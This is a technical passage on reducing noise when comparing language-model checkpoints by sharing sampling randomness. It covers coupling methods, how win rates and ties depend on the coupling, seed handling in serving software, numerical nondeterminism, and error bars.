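Coupling linked the two models' answers most strongly when the improvement was smallest. At step 10, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero on a set of 64 test prompts, even with 64 independent runs per prompt. By step 250, the improvement was much clearer, but seven out of eight answers differed even under the coupling that maximizes the chance of identical answers.

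A further experiment varied the length limit directly. It used Qwen2.5-7B, trained on a fixed set of answers at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, and again coupled whole outputs:

| Training step | Identical answers, limit of 256 tokens | Identical answers, limit of 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 92% |
| 8 | 79% | 72% |
| 32 | 16% | 8% |

The shorter limit cut off 99% of answers, and the longer one about 10%. Raising the limit halved agreement at step 32, although the average score at that step had risen by only 0.08 points on the ten-point scale. Two checkpoints may therefore produce different answers even when their measured quality is similar. This experiment did not test shared noise, with which agreement should fall even faster.

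### Whether shared seeds are brittle

These results contradict a literal reading of Wang's objection that a fixed seed "only works on the exact same model". Sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed on one-letter answers by 40% when comparing Llama 1B and 3B, which differ in size. It also reduced variance by about a quarter when comparing the Qwen checkpoints, whose weights differed after reinforcement learning.

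A weaker version of the objection is well supported. The benefit of coupling shrinks quickly as the models become less similar, and it disappears when they are very different. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a saving measured on one pair of models will apply to another.

The objection also concerns reusing one fixed seed, which is different from coupled generation. Fixing the seed makes a score repeatable, but the score still depends partly on chance, and the effect of chance may differ once the developer changes the model. Coupled generation gives each of many seeds to both models, so the estimate improves to the extent that the two models' scores are positively correlated. In the benchmark study, coupled generation did about as well as independent generation for pairs without a positive correlation. The size of the gain is therefore unreliable, but the comparison is valid even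 when there is no gain.

### Other tests from 2026

Wen applied maximal couplings to groups of models in two language-model tasks, reward-model evaluation and multiple-choice questions. The method gave a better trade-off between precision and the amount of feedback needed than independent runs did.

*Cord* (2026) shares token-sampling noise between decoding settings of a single diffusion language model, a type of model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It proves that if two settings are drawn independently from the same distribution, sharing noise never increases the variance of the difference between their rewards. For any given noise, the two settings have the same expected reward, so the covariance of their rewards is the variance of that expected reward, which can't be negative. The guarantee doesn't extend to two fixed checkpoints, because their expected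 rewards can differ for the same noise.

None of these experiments tests long reasoning, agents that act over many steps, or safety-relevant behaviours such as refusals, so the figures above may not apply to them. The first few words often determine whether a response is a refusal, whereas a judge's score for an open-ended answer can depend on the whole text. Shared noise might therefore help more with refusals than the 23% to 32% that Zhang and colleagues measured, provided the checkpoints usually begin their answers similarly. Agents are likely to be harder to couple, because they make more choices and their surroundings may add randomness that the model's seed does not control.

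### Comparison with an economic simulation

In Sharma's economic simulator, one seed controls all the randomness, including the initial conditions, the environment and the learning process. The correlation between paired runs with and without a basic income varied with the training objective and the outcome measured:

| Objective of the simulated government | Correlation of GDP | Correlation of wealth inequality |
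|---|---|---|
| Raise GDP | 0.917 | 0.681 |
| Raise GDP and reduce inequality | 0.993 | 0.963 |
| Reduce inequality | 0.951 | 0.910 |

With the combined objective, pairing made the 95% interval for the effect on GDP per person about ten times narrower. Matching that precision with independent runs would take about a hundred times as many runs. The paired runs also showed a higher ratio of taxes to GDP under the basic income. The interval for this difference was 0.008 to 0.081 with pairing and −0.058 to 0.147 without it.

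If the two models' scores have equal variances, the language-model results can also be expressed as correlations. Shared noise produced an average correlation of about 0.23 to 0.32 between the original Qwen model and its reinforcement-learning checkpoints. After the eight very small training steps, the correlation was about 0.64 for Qwen and 0.88 for SmolLM2. In these experiments, correlations on long text reached the simulator's range only when training had barely changed the model.

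## Measures whose value depends on the coupling

The difference between two checkpoints' average scores is the same under every coupling, so an evaluator can link the runs purely to reduce noise. Many comparisons instead report measures such as how often one model's answer beats the other's, how often they tie, or the share of prompts on which the models differ. Linking the runs changes the true values of these measures as well as the precision of the estimates.

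Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, give an example with two fair coins. The first coin wins if it shows heads and the second shows tails. It wins a quarter of the time if the tosses are independent, and never if the coins always land the same way up. The difference between the coins' average results is 0 in both cases.

More generally, let f(X, Y) be any quantity computed from a pair of outputs. Suppose A can produce outputs i and k, and B can produce j and l. Moving a little probability from the pairs (i, j) and (k, l) to the pairs (i, l) and (k, j) leaves both models' distributions unchanged. The average of f stays the same only if

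f(i, j) + f(k, l) = f(i, l) + f(k, j)

This holds for all choices of outputs only when f is the sum of a function of X and a function of Y. The score difference r(X) − r(Y) has this form, but the indicator of a win for A does not. For example, if i and j are successes and k and l are failures, then (i, j) and (k, l) are ties, while (i, l) is a win for A.

### Wins and ties with two possible answers

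Suppose every answer to a prompt is either good or bad, and that A gives a good one with probability p and B with a higher probability q. In independent runs, A wins with probability p(1 − q) and B with probability q(1 − p). The gap between the two win rates is

q(1 − p) − p(1 − q) = q − p

When the models share noise under a counterfactually stable rule, which switches only to an answer that has become relatively more likely, B must give the good answer whenever A does. A therefore never wins, and B wins with probability q − p. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove this for single-token answers. The gap between the win rates is the same as before, but both rates are lower and ties are more common.

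With success rates of 50% and 52%, common ways of reporting the comparison give these results:

| Measure | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| B wins | 26% | 2% |
| A wins | 24% | 0% |
| Ties | 50% | 98% |
| B's wins minus A's | 2 points | 2 points |
| B's score, counting a tie as half a win | 51% | 51% |
| B's share of wins, ignoring ties | 52% | 100% |

Ignoring ties makes a two-point advantage look like a 100% win rate when the runs are coupled. Subtracting losses from wins, or counting each tie as half a win, gives the same result under both couplings. For yes-or-no scores, wins minus losses equals the difference in average scores.

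### A ranking that changes with the coupling

With two models and yes-or-no scores, the same model has the higher win rate under every coupling, because the gap doesn't change. With three models, the order can change. In an example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, three models answer two equally common prompts, and each model's win rate is its average against the other two:

| Model | Success, prompt 1 | Success, prompt 2 | Average success | Win rate, independent | Win rate, linked |
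|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% | 5.25% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% | 2.25% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% | 3% |

For instance, Model 1 beats Model 2 in 0.4 × 0.52 = 20.8% of independent comparisons on the first prompt and 1 × 0.1 = 10% on the second, an average of 15.4%. In linked comparisons, it wins 0% and 10%, an average of 5%. Switching from independent to linked runs moves Model 1 from last place to first.

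This happens because a success counts as a win only if the opponent fails. Model 1's advantage is on the second prompt, where its opponents fail only about a tenth of the time. In independent runs, an extra percentage point of success on that prompt adds about 0.1 points to its win rate, compared with about half a point on the first prompt. In linked runs, each point by which a model's success rate exceeds its opponent's adds a full point to its win rate on either prompt.

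The linked order here matches the order of average success, but it doesn't always. Suppose one model always succeeds on the first prompt and never on the second, while two identical models succeed 60% of the time on each. The first model has a lower average than the other two, 50% against 60%, but a higher linked win rate, 20% against 15%, because the identical models always tie with each other. With independent runs, the win rates are 20% and 27%, which matches the order of average success. Ranking by linked wins alone therefore penalises a model for having close copies among its competitors, which matters when an evaluator compares several quantised versions of one model.

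In both examples, wins minus losses gives the same order as average success under either coupling. The reversals come from leaving ties out of the ranking.

Counting ties does not solve the problem when answers can have more than two levels of quality. Suppose A picks uniformly from tokens 1, 2 and 3, and B from tokens 2, 3 and 4. Tokens 1 and 4 score 0, token 2 scores 1 and token 3 scores 2, so both models have the same distribution of scores. Inverse-transform sampling always gives B the token after A's, so B wins two-thirds of the comparisons and A wins one-third. Each model wins a third of the comparisons with independent runs and a sixth with shared Gumbel noise.

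### Verdicts from a judge

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the effect on open-ended questions. They took 500 prompts from LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, and generated short answers at temperature 1 with ten seeds per prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which of two answers was better or whether they tied.

Coupled sampling produced more ties than independent sampling, with reported increases of 11% to 24%. This agrees with the accompanying proof that coupling makes ties more likely when two models are similar enough. Coupling also changed a ranking by separating the Llama 8B model from its 8-bit copy, which were indistinguishable in independent runs.

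That separation is less certain than the reported margin suggests. The study gives a margin of ±0.0020 for each win rate, computed from 25,000 comparisons (500 prompts, ten seeds and five opponents). Even if all 25,000 verdicts were independent, a 95% interval would be about ±0.006. The narrower margin may be reasonable for re-runs of these 500 prompts, but a conclusion about new prompts needs a wider one.

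Even with linking, some quantised copies in the Qwen and Mistral families ranked above the original models. Quantisation could have improved those copies slightly, but ranking by wins alone can also produce this order.

An evaluator can use a judge and still get a result that does not depend on the coupling by having the judge compare each model's answer with the same fixed reference answer. Each verdict then involves only one random output, so the coupling does not affect the difference between the two models' win rates against the reference. It can still make the estimate of that difference more precise.

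### Whether chance confounds independent win rates

Corvelo Benz and colleagues argue that when models are ranked from independent runs, one model's apparent advantage may be due to chance. When two models share their random numbers, neither can win just by having a luckier draw. Two identical models, for example, always tie under shared noise, but each wins some comparisons when they are run independently.

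"Confounded" is too strong a word for this, because a confounder pushes a comparison in one direction, whereas independent draws favour neither of two identical models, and their wins cancel on average. An independent win rate accurately measures how often someone who sees one fresh answer from each model will prefer B's. Chatbot Arena voters make this kind of comparison, since they see two answers generated without shared random numbers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) makes a more general case for win rates by proving that a form of win rate is the only evaluation consistent with both people's preferences and how often each output occurs.

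A second objection is that two models have no unique linked win rate. Their weights determine each model's output distribution but not how to pair their outputs. Gumbel-max and inverse-transform sampling are both correct samplers, yet in the four-token example B comes out better than A under only one of them. Independent sampling at least requires no further choice, because the two distributions alone determine its win rate.

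Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they want to know the probability that a patient does better with a treatment than without it, because no patient provides both outcomes. *Who's Winning?* (2026) notes that data generally cannot reveal this probability, because it depends on the unknown joint distribution of the two outcomes. Researchers often compare randomly chosen treated and untreated patients instead, which can give the opposite answer. In an example from Even and Josse, a treatment helps two-thirds of patients and harms the rest, but the treated patient does better in only four-ninths of random comparisons. This happens because the patients it would harm do better untreated than any treated patient does.

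Even and Josse propose comparing different patients who have the same relevant characteristics. If we treat the prompt as those characteristics, the equivalent for language models is to compare independent runs of the two models on the same prompt. This avoids misleading comparisons between easy and hard prompts without assuming how the models' random draws are coupled.

### The dispute over counterfactual stability

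Under shared noise, B's output can also be read counterfactually, as what B would have written in the run that produced A's answer. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, warn against reaching such conclusions by assuming counterfactual stability. They argue that the assumption must be justified by knowledge of the application and can permit outcomes it seems designed to exclude.

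In their example, a treatment changes the probabilities of three outcomes:

| | Bad | Better | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| With treatment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. A patient whose outcome was "better" without treatment should have had "better" or "best" with it. But treatment makes "better" less likely and leaves the probability of "bad" unchanged, so stability allows a switch to "bad". With shared Gumbel noise, about 6% of these patients would switch to "bad". Ordering the outcomes from worst to best and sampling with one shared random number would never produce such a switch.

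Haugh and Singal also prove that Gumbel-max sampling is not the only stable rule, so assuming stability does not determine a single value. They therefore calculate the highest and lowest values that any joint distribution allows. For one hypothetical patient who died of breast cancer after an insurer refused to cover screening, the probability that screening would have saved her was above 85% under every joint distribution. The range was about 10 percentage points wide without further assumptions and about 5 when stability was assumed. For another patient, whose cancer was detected but who died anyway, the lower limit was close to 0 and the range was much wider.

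Counterfactual questions about language models differ from those in medicine because the evaluator chooses the sampling rule and can run both models with it. If a deployed system uses Gumbel-max sampling with recorded noise, the question "what would B have written with this noise?" has a definite answer that anyone can check by running B. In medicine, nobody chose the mechanism that determines a patient's outcome, so a wrong assumption about it gives a wrong answer.

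This reply justifies counterfactual statements about a particular sampler, but not about the two models in general. A different sampler could give a different counterfactual answer without changing either model's behaviour. Haugh and Singal's idea of reporting a range is more suitable for general claims. If model A succeeds 50% of the time and model B 52%, for example, B's win rate can be anywhere from 2% to 50%, depending on the coupling.

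The objection does not affect the use of shared noise to estimate a difference in averages, which is the same under every coupling.

### How often two models differ

Two models can have the same average score but differ on many individual answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compares language models with their quantised copies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but under most of the quantisation methods a large share of answers flipped between right and wrong. A developer may care about these flips even when they cancel out in the average.

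Flips depend on the coupling when the models sample their answers, but not when each model always gives its most likely answer. If two models have success rates of 50% and 52%, their scores can differ on anywhere from 2% to 98% of runs, depending on the coupling, and they differ on 50% when the runs are independent. Most of that 50% is sampling noise, since two identical models that each succeed half the time would also differ on 50% of independent runs.

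The problem is likely to be worst on the questions that quantisation affects most. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), Proskurina and colleagues found that 4-bit quantisation reduces confidence disproportionately on questions where the full model's confidence was already low. On such questions, even independent runs of the full model would often disagree with each other.

The smallest possible disagreement avoids this problem because it depends only on the two models' distributions. For outputs, it is the total variation distance (TV) on each prompt, averaged over prompts. For yes-or-no scores, it is the average of |d(x)|, the absolute difference between the models' success rates on prompt x. This average can be much smaller than the average TV.

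TV can also approximate the flip rate, which is how often the most likely answer changes. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites Almeida Felicio's finding that the flip rate was close to the average TV between the original and compressed distributions for 19 language models. But the two measures are not interchangeable. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that changing the temperature of both models changes the TV but leaves every flip unchanged. The ratio between the two measures approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0.

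The smallest possible disagreement rate is the TV. For one-letter answers, the evaluator can calculate it directly from the two sets of probabilities. For long outputs, the disagreement rate under tokenwise coupling can be far higher than the TV, as with the biased coins, so it is better to estimate the TV by scoring A's outputs under B.

The average of |d(x)| has a different weakness, because random errors in the two success rates do not cancel once the evaluator takes absolute values. With ten independent runs per prompt, two identical models that succeed half the time would appear to differ by an average of about 18 percentage points per prompt. Shared noise would correctly give 0 for identical models and should reduce the error for similar ones.

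### Matching the coupling to the question

| Question | Measure | Suitable coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoint scores higher on average, and by how much? | Difference in average scores | Any, preferably the one with the lowest variance |
| How often would people prefer a fresh answer from B to one from A? | Win rate, with ties reported | Independent |
| Would this output have changed if B had received the same random numbers? | Disagreement under a named sampler | That sampler's shared noise |
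| What is the least that the two models' outputs can differ? | Average TV | Maximal coupling of complete outputs |
| What is the least that their yes-or-no scores can differ? | Average of \|d(x)\| | One that pairs successes as often as possible |

An evaluator can estimate both the linked and the independent win rate from the same set of answers. Suppose models A and B each run on a prompt with the same ten seeds. Comparing answers from the same seed gives ten linked comparisons. Comparing each of A's answers with B's answers from the other nine seeds gives 90 more, each between two independent answers. These 90 comparisons estimate the independent win rate without bias and require no further generation. However, the judge has to read all of them, and because they share answers, they provide less information than 90 fresh pairs would.

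## Making two models share randomness in practice

Giving two models the same seed does not guarantee that they use the same random numbers for the same choices. A seed fixes only the sequence of numbers, and the software that runs the model determines which output, position and token each number is used for.

### Why the same seed may not link two runs

The serving program vLLM processes requests in batches. At each step, its sampler uses one random number per vocabulary token for every request. If the requests don't have their own seeds, a single generator produces all these numbers. Suppose the third output in a batch ends after 20 tokens under checkpoint A and after 50 under checkpoint B. From position 21 onwards, the two batches contain different requests, so the other outputs can receive different random numbers even though both runs started with the same seed.

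On GPUs, vLLM creates a separate random number generator for each request that has its own seed. On CPUs, it ignores these seeds if any request in the batch lacks one.

A difference in vocabulary size can also misalign the random numbers. Suppose A has 100,000 tokens and B has 100,008, because fine-tuning added eight special ones. If each model takes its numbers from the stream in order, the tokens they share get the same numbers at position 1. At position 2, A's token 9 gets the same number as B's token 1, so the same token no longer gets the same number in both models.

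Finally, both runs must use the same sampling rule. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that vLLM uses Gumbel-max sampling, whereas Hugging Face's software uses inverse-transform sampling. Speculative decoding can also stop the runs from sharing randomness, because its accept-or-reject steps use random numbers too. In SGLang, another serving program, a request's seed applies under speculative decoding only if the user turns on a deterministic mode, according to its documentation, *Deterministic Inference*.

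### Labelling every random number

A safer method computes each noise value from a label that says what the value is for. A hash function turns the label into a fixed but random-looking number:

```
noise(prompt, repeat, position, token):
    h = first 52 bits of hash(experiment, prompt, repeat, position, token)
    u = (h + 0.5) / 2^52
    return -log(-log(u))

next_token(logits, temperature, prompt, repeat, position):
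    scaled  = logits / temperature
    allowed = tokens that remain after top-k and top-p truncation
    return the allowed token with the largest
           scaled[token] + noise(prompt, repeat, position, token)
```

The label omits the checkpoint's name, so both checkpoints get the same noise. Batching, early stopping and vocabulary size no longer affect the noise, because each value is independent of how many were drawn before it. As a precedent, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes replacing PyTorch's standard sampling function, whose results vary with batching, with one that takes Gumbel noise from a seeded hash.

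An evaluator who can't change the sampler can get most of the benefit by computing a seed from the prompt and the repeat number and sending it with the request. The server then uses the seed to generate the randomness for each position and token.

The label has to include the prompt. Suppose that on each of 500 prompts, A begins with "Sorry" 52% of the time and B 50%, and both otherwise begin with "Sure". Suppose also that the first word determines whether the output is a refusal. With fresh noise for each prompt, one linked run per prompt estimates the two-point difference with a standard error of 0.6 points. If all the prompts share the same noise, A and B differ either on every prompt or on none. The estimate is then 100 points in 2% of passes and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is 14 points regardless of the number of prompts. Worse, a standard error computed across prompts would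 be 0, because every prompt in a pass shows the same difference.

This mistake is easy to make. In deterministic mode, SGLang gives every request the seed 42 unless the user chooses another.

### When a model differs from itself

Rounding can make two runs with identical weights and identical noise produce different text. Computers round each intermediate sum (if they kept only three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 would come to 1,250), so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines traced the problem to batch size, which can change that order. The resulting tiny changes in the logits can change which token is sampled when two are almost tied.

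In one test, Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Using code that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size made all 1,000 answers identical. On a smaller model, this code increased the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

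LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. Every test gave exactly one distinct output with the deterministic mode, whereas 50 trials of one test gave as many as 18 without it.

Higher precision also helps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 32-bit arithmetic largely removes nondeterminism at temperature 0. A method with less overhead, from *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), adds less than 4% to response times for small batches, but it narrows the gap between precisions without guaranteeing identical outputs.

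Karvonen and colleagues measured the effect under shared Gumbel noise at temperature 1. Their aim was to check whether a company serving a model runs it as advertised. They generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 chat prompts, then recomputed every token from the same preceding text with the original settings and noise. The table gives the share of tokens that matched:

| Difference between generating and checking | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
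|---|---|---|---|
| None intended | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Older type of graphics processor | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face software, with vLLM's sampling rule | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Top-p 0.85 instead of 0.95 | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| 8-bit weights | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Different seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The reported standard deviations imply that about 0.6% of Llama's tokens and 0.8% of Qwen3-8B's failed to match, even though no difference was intended. If those rates were constant, half of all pairs of outputs from a single model would diverge within roughly 85 to 110 tokens.

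Reproducible arithmetic is slower, but it is worth using when the checkpoints are close enough. Suppose that token 100 determines the score and that the change in weights alone makes 0.2% of linked tokens differ. Under the simple timing model used earlier, linking with reproducible arithmetic leaves 18% of the sampling variance. If rounding makes another 0.6% of tokens differ, linking leaves 55%, so avoiding those differences is worth a 34% slowdown. If the weights alone make 5% of tokens differ, almost every pair has split by token 100 anyway, and reproducible arithmetic helps very little.

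Rounding weakens the coupling but should not bias the comparison toward either checkpoint if both run on the same hardware and software at the same precision. Outputs stored months ago may not meet that condition.

### Temperature and truncation

Both checkpoints should use the same temperature and truncation settings unless the evaluator wants to compare those settings. In the table, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 changed the two 8-billion-parameter models' tokens about as much as using 8-bit weights did. Changing the temperature also changes the output distribution, so it can affect the true difference as well as the noise.

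Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In both cases, the sampler sets the log-probability of each removed token to minus infinity before adding noise, so the token cannot be sampled whatever its noise value. With labelled noise, removing a token leaves the other tokens' noise values unchanged.

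Corvelo Benz and colleagues assume in their theorem on similar models that every token has positive probability, so the theorem doesn't cover truncated samplers. The argument from Harris's inequality still applies to these samplers, because a token that can never be selected doesn't change the direction in which noise moves the scores.

Truncation causes more trouble for whole-output coupling. Karvonen and colleagues kept at most 50 tokens and a top-p of 0.95. About 1% of the 4-bit models' tokens were outside the set that the original model's sampler allowed. At that rate, only about 1% of 512-token outputs would contain no such token and so could match. Even with unchanged weights, rounding pushed 0.04% to 0.05% of the 8-billion-parameter models' tokens outside the set. Roughly a fifth of 512-token outputs would then contain a token that the scoring pass gives probability 0, even though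 the same model wrote it. Whole-output coupling is therefore safer without truncation, if the evaluator can accept a comparison of the untruncated models.

By default, vLLM's sampler returns raw log-probabilities. Coupling truncated outputs requires the ones that remain after truncation, which a separate setting returns.

### Different vocabularies

If two vocabularies mostly overlap, the label can contain the token's text instead of its number, so that "Sorry" gets the same noise in both models. Each token in a vocabulary still needs its own label, since two tokens with identical noise would not be sampled correctly. The two models' end-of-sequence tokens should share a label even if their names differ.

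Sharing randomness by token position works poorly when the models divide text differently. One model may write "refuse" as a single token and the other as "ref" and "use", after which their positions no longer correspond.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting both models to predict one character at a time, though they do not test this. The probability that the next character is "c" is then the total probability of all continuations that begin with "c". After "ca", the sum must include tokens such as "can" that the model would have begun earlier, as well as every other way of dividing the text into tokens. Existing methods approximate these sums, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues warn that the approximation might not preserve the models' relative performance.

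This would be a bias, so more runs would not remove it. If the conversion raised one model's refusal rate by one percentage point and left the other's unchanged, the estimated difference would be off by the same amount. Checking for this requires comparing each converted model with its original, and those runs could take as much computation as the linking saves.

### What access each coupling needs

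| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Shared noise, with the server sampling | A seed for each request, and the same known sampling rule for both models |
| Shared noise, with the evaluator sampling | Each model's full next-token distribution at every step |
| Tokenwise maximal or transport coupling | Both full distributions together at every step |
| Maximal coupling of whole outputs | The probability of any given text under both models, with the sampler's settings applied |

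Daliri and colleagues show that two models on separate machines can couple their samples through a short exchange, without sending a full distribution. Their method comes within any chosen ε of maximal agreement and sends an average number of bits proportional to log(n/ε), where n is the vocabulary size.

An evaluator can set up any of these couplings for models with open weights. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that closed models can be coupled too, since shared noise requires only next-token probabilities. They suggest that companies could run the coupled sampling internally or share the probabilities with evaluation platforms.

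If an interface returns only text, an outside user can't link the two models' runs. A seed setting is enough only if the provider also says how the seed produces noise. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues were still urging companies that serve open models to adopt a common sampling method and let users set its seed. If an interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, the user can sample from those with shared noise, but this compares two truncated models and takes a separate request for every token. As of 2026, coupling is therefore practical mainly for open models and for developers testing their own.

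### Running a checkpoint against itself

Before comparing A with B, the evaluator should compare A with A:

1. Run A on a sample of the prompts with labelled noise.
2. Run A again with the same noise, but shuffle the prompts and change how many the server handles at once.
3. Compare the texts, the positions of the first differences and the scores.

The shuffling is essential because repeating exactly the same job recreates the same batches. The outputs may then match perfectly even if rounding would make them diverge in a real comparison, where the batches differ because B's outputs end at different times from A's.

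| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All texts match | The link works and the arithmetic is reproducible |
| Texts split at scattered, mostly late positions | Rounding |
| Many texts differ at the first token | The runs do not share noise or settings |
| First tokens match, but most texts split soon after | The random numbers shift between positions |
| Texts match but scores differ | The scoring itself is random |

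The share of matching tokens is a poor test of whether the seeds match, because 76% to 85% of tokens matched in the table above even with different seeds. For a better test, the evaluator recomputes the log-probability plus noise for each candidate token and measures how far the chosen token's sum falls below the largest. This gap is usually small when rounding causes it and often large when the noise is wrong. For Qwen3-30B, Karvonen and colleagues could recognise a wrong seed almost perfectly from the average gap over 100 tokens.

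The control also shows how much of the variance reduction rounding will remove. If score differences between two coupled runs of A have half the variance of those between independent runs, coupling A with a different checkpoint is unlikely to reduce the variance by more than half.

### Error bars for linked runs

The error bar outlined earlier starts from the average difference within each prompt. With k linked runs on each of N prompts, this is

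dᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ are the two scores in run j on prompt i. The estimate D̂ is the average of the N values dᵢ, and its standard error is

SE = √( Σᵢ (dᵢ − D̂)² / (N(N − 1)) )

An approximate 95% interval is D̂ ± 1.96 × SE. If some prompts are rewordings of each other, the evaluator should average over each group of rewordings and treat the group as one prompt.

A common mistake is to treat all N × k pairs as independent observations. Linking makes this error more serious, because it removes sampling noise but leaves the differences between prompts. Suppose there are 100 prompts with ten runs each, the prompt variance is 0.01, and linking lowers the sampling variance of a single pair from 0.09 to 0.01:

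| Runs | Correct standard error | Treating 1,000 pairs as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.38 points | 1.00 points |
| Linked | 1.05 points | 0.45 points |

If the conclusion concerns only these N prompts, the standard error should include only sampling noise. With sᵢ² as the variance of the k differences on prompt i, it is

SE = (1/N) √( Σᵢ sᵢ² / k )

Both formulas can understate the error when almost all linked runs match, as in the experiment with eight training steps. If one linked run on each of 500 prompts shows no differences, the scores could still differ on up to about 0.6% of runs, at 95% confidence. For yes-or-no scores, the true difference between the models' average scores could be just as large.

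## Other ways to reduce the noise of a model comparison

Coupling two checkpoints requires control over their samplers. A developer can often get a precise comparison more simply, and for some prompts doesn't need to sample.

### Reading the probabilities of short answers

If the answer is a single token, one pass through the network gives the probability of every possible answer. The sum over the correct tokens is the checkpoint's exact expected score on that prompt:

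a(x) = Σ A(i | x), over correct tokens i

If b(x) is computed the same way for checkpoint B, the estimate is the average of d(x) = a(x) − b(x) over the N prompts. Its variance is Var d(x) / N, which contains only prompt noise. No coupling can match this on yes-or-no scores, because even the best one leaves a sampling variance of |d(x)| − d(x)² on each prompt.

Miller recommended this method in 2024. In one example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one sampled answer per question, two samples reduce the variance of its average score by a third, four by a half and six by five-ninths. Exact probabilities reduce it by two-thirds, the most that any number of samples could achieve. If two such models have exact scores with a correlation of 0.5 across questions, taking differences question by question then halves the variance of the comparison,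 from 1/6 to 1/12. (Miller gives 1/9, which is an arithmetic slip.)

The method also works for fixed answers of a few tokens. The evaluator multiplies the token probabilities to get the probability of an answer, then adds up the probabilities of all acceptable forms, such as "1000" and "1,000". The method fails when a model reasons before answering, because the evaluator would have to sum over every possible line of reasoning. The evaluator can still sample the reasoning and then compute the probability of the correct answer instead of sampling an answer. With independent runs, this never increases the variance, but it helps little if the reasoning has already made the answer nearly certain.

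### Running each prompt more often

Averaging over independent runs works at any length and needs no access to seeds or probabilities. By the rule given earlier, matching linked runs whose scores have a within-prompt correlation of ρ takes 1 / (1 − ρ) times as many independent pairs:

| Within-prompt correlation | Independent pairs that match ten linked pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 14 |
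| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 |

If a linked pair takes c times as many resources as an unlinked one, linking is worthwhile only when the correlation ρ is above 1 − 1/c. In the reinforcement-learning experiment by Zhang and colleagues, whole-output coupling took 41% to 49% more generation time, so ρ would have to be above about 0.3, counting generation time alone.

Judging costs also matter, because Zhang and colleagues score only the answers whose scores do not cancel. In the comparison of the original model with the checkpoint at step 10, 60% to 80% of the distinct answers needed no score. At step 250, only 6% to 7% needed none. Reporting the original model's own average score as well removes the saving, because every answer then needs a score.

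Zhang and colleagues needed eight runs per prompt with whole-output coupling, or 16 independent runs, to bring the combined standard error of three comparisons down to 0.04 points on the judge's ten-point scale. The coupled runs cost 46% to 51% less, including judging. They tested only 4, 8 and 16 runs, but the results at 16 runs also imply a saving of about half at equal precision. When they recalculated the costs with judging at a quarter of its price, shared token noise became the cheapest option at 16 runs.

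Halving the standard error by averaging takes four times as many runs. On a fixed set of prompts, an evaluator can do better by giving each prompt a number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of its score difference. If a fifth of the prompts contribute all the sampling noise, and contribute equally, moving every repeat to those prompts cuts the variance fivefold.

Pilot runs can identify the noisy prompts. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2026) uses repeated generations to score each prompt's difficulty by how often the model answers correctly. The final estimate should leave out the pilot results, because using them to choose the number of further runs can bias the combined average.

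### Reweighting one checkpoint's outputs

Importance weighting estimates checkpoint B's average score from outputs that checkpoint A wrote. Each output y gets the weight w(y) = B(y) / A(y), so texts that B would write more often count for more. The weights average 1 over A's outputs, so subtracting any fixed constant c from the scores leaves the estimate unbiased:

d(x) = average over outputs from A of (1 − w(y)) × (r(y) − c)

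Checkpoint B has to process A's outputs but does not generate any of its own, and the judge scores only one set of answers. If the checkpoints are identical, every weight is 1 and the estimate is exactly 0. For yes-or-no scores, setting c to ½ makes (r − c)² equal ¼, so the variance of one run is Var(w)/4 − d(x)².

The weakness is that w is a product of one ratio per token. At each position, the ratio of B's probability to A's averages 1, and its average distance from 1 is twice the total variation distance (TV). Its variance is therefore at least 4 × TV². If the TV is e at every position, multiplying over n tokens gives

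1 + Var(w) ≥ (1 + 4e²)ⁿ

| TV per token | Least Var(w), 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 21,000 | 440 million |

The biased coins from earlier come very close to this minimum. When both checkpoints succeed half the time, independent runs have a variance of 0.5, so reweighting is better only while Var(w) is below about 2. This allows at most about 2,700 tokens at a TV of 0.01 and 110 tokens at a TV of 0.05.

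Zhang and colleagues' agreement rates under whole-output coupling give a rough idea of how reweighting would do on real checkpoints. If the logarithm of w follows a normal distribution, the agreement rate determines Var(w):

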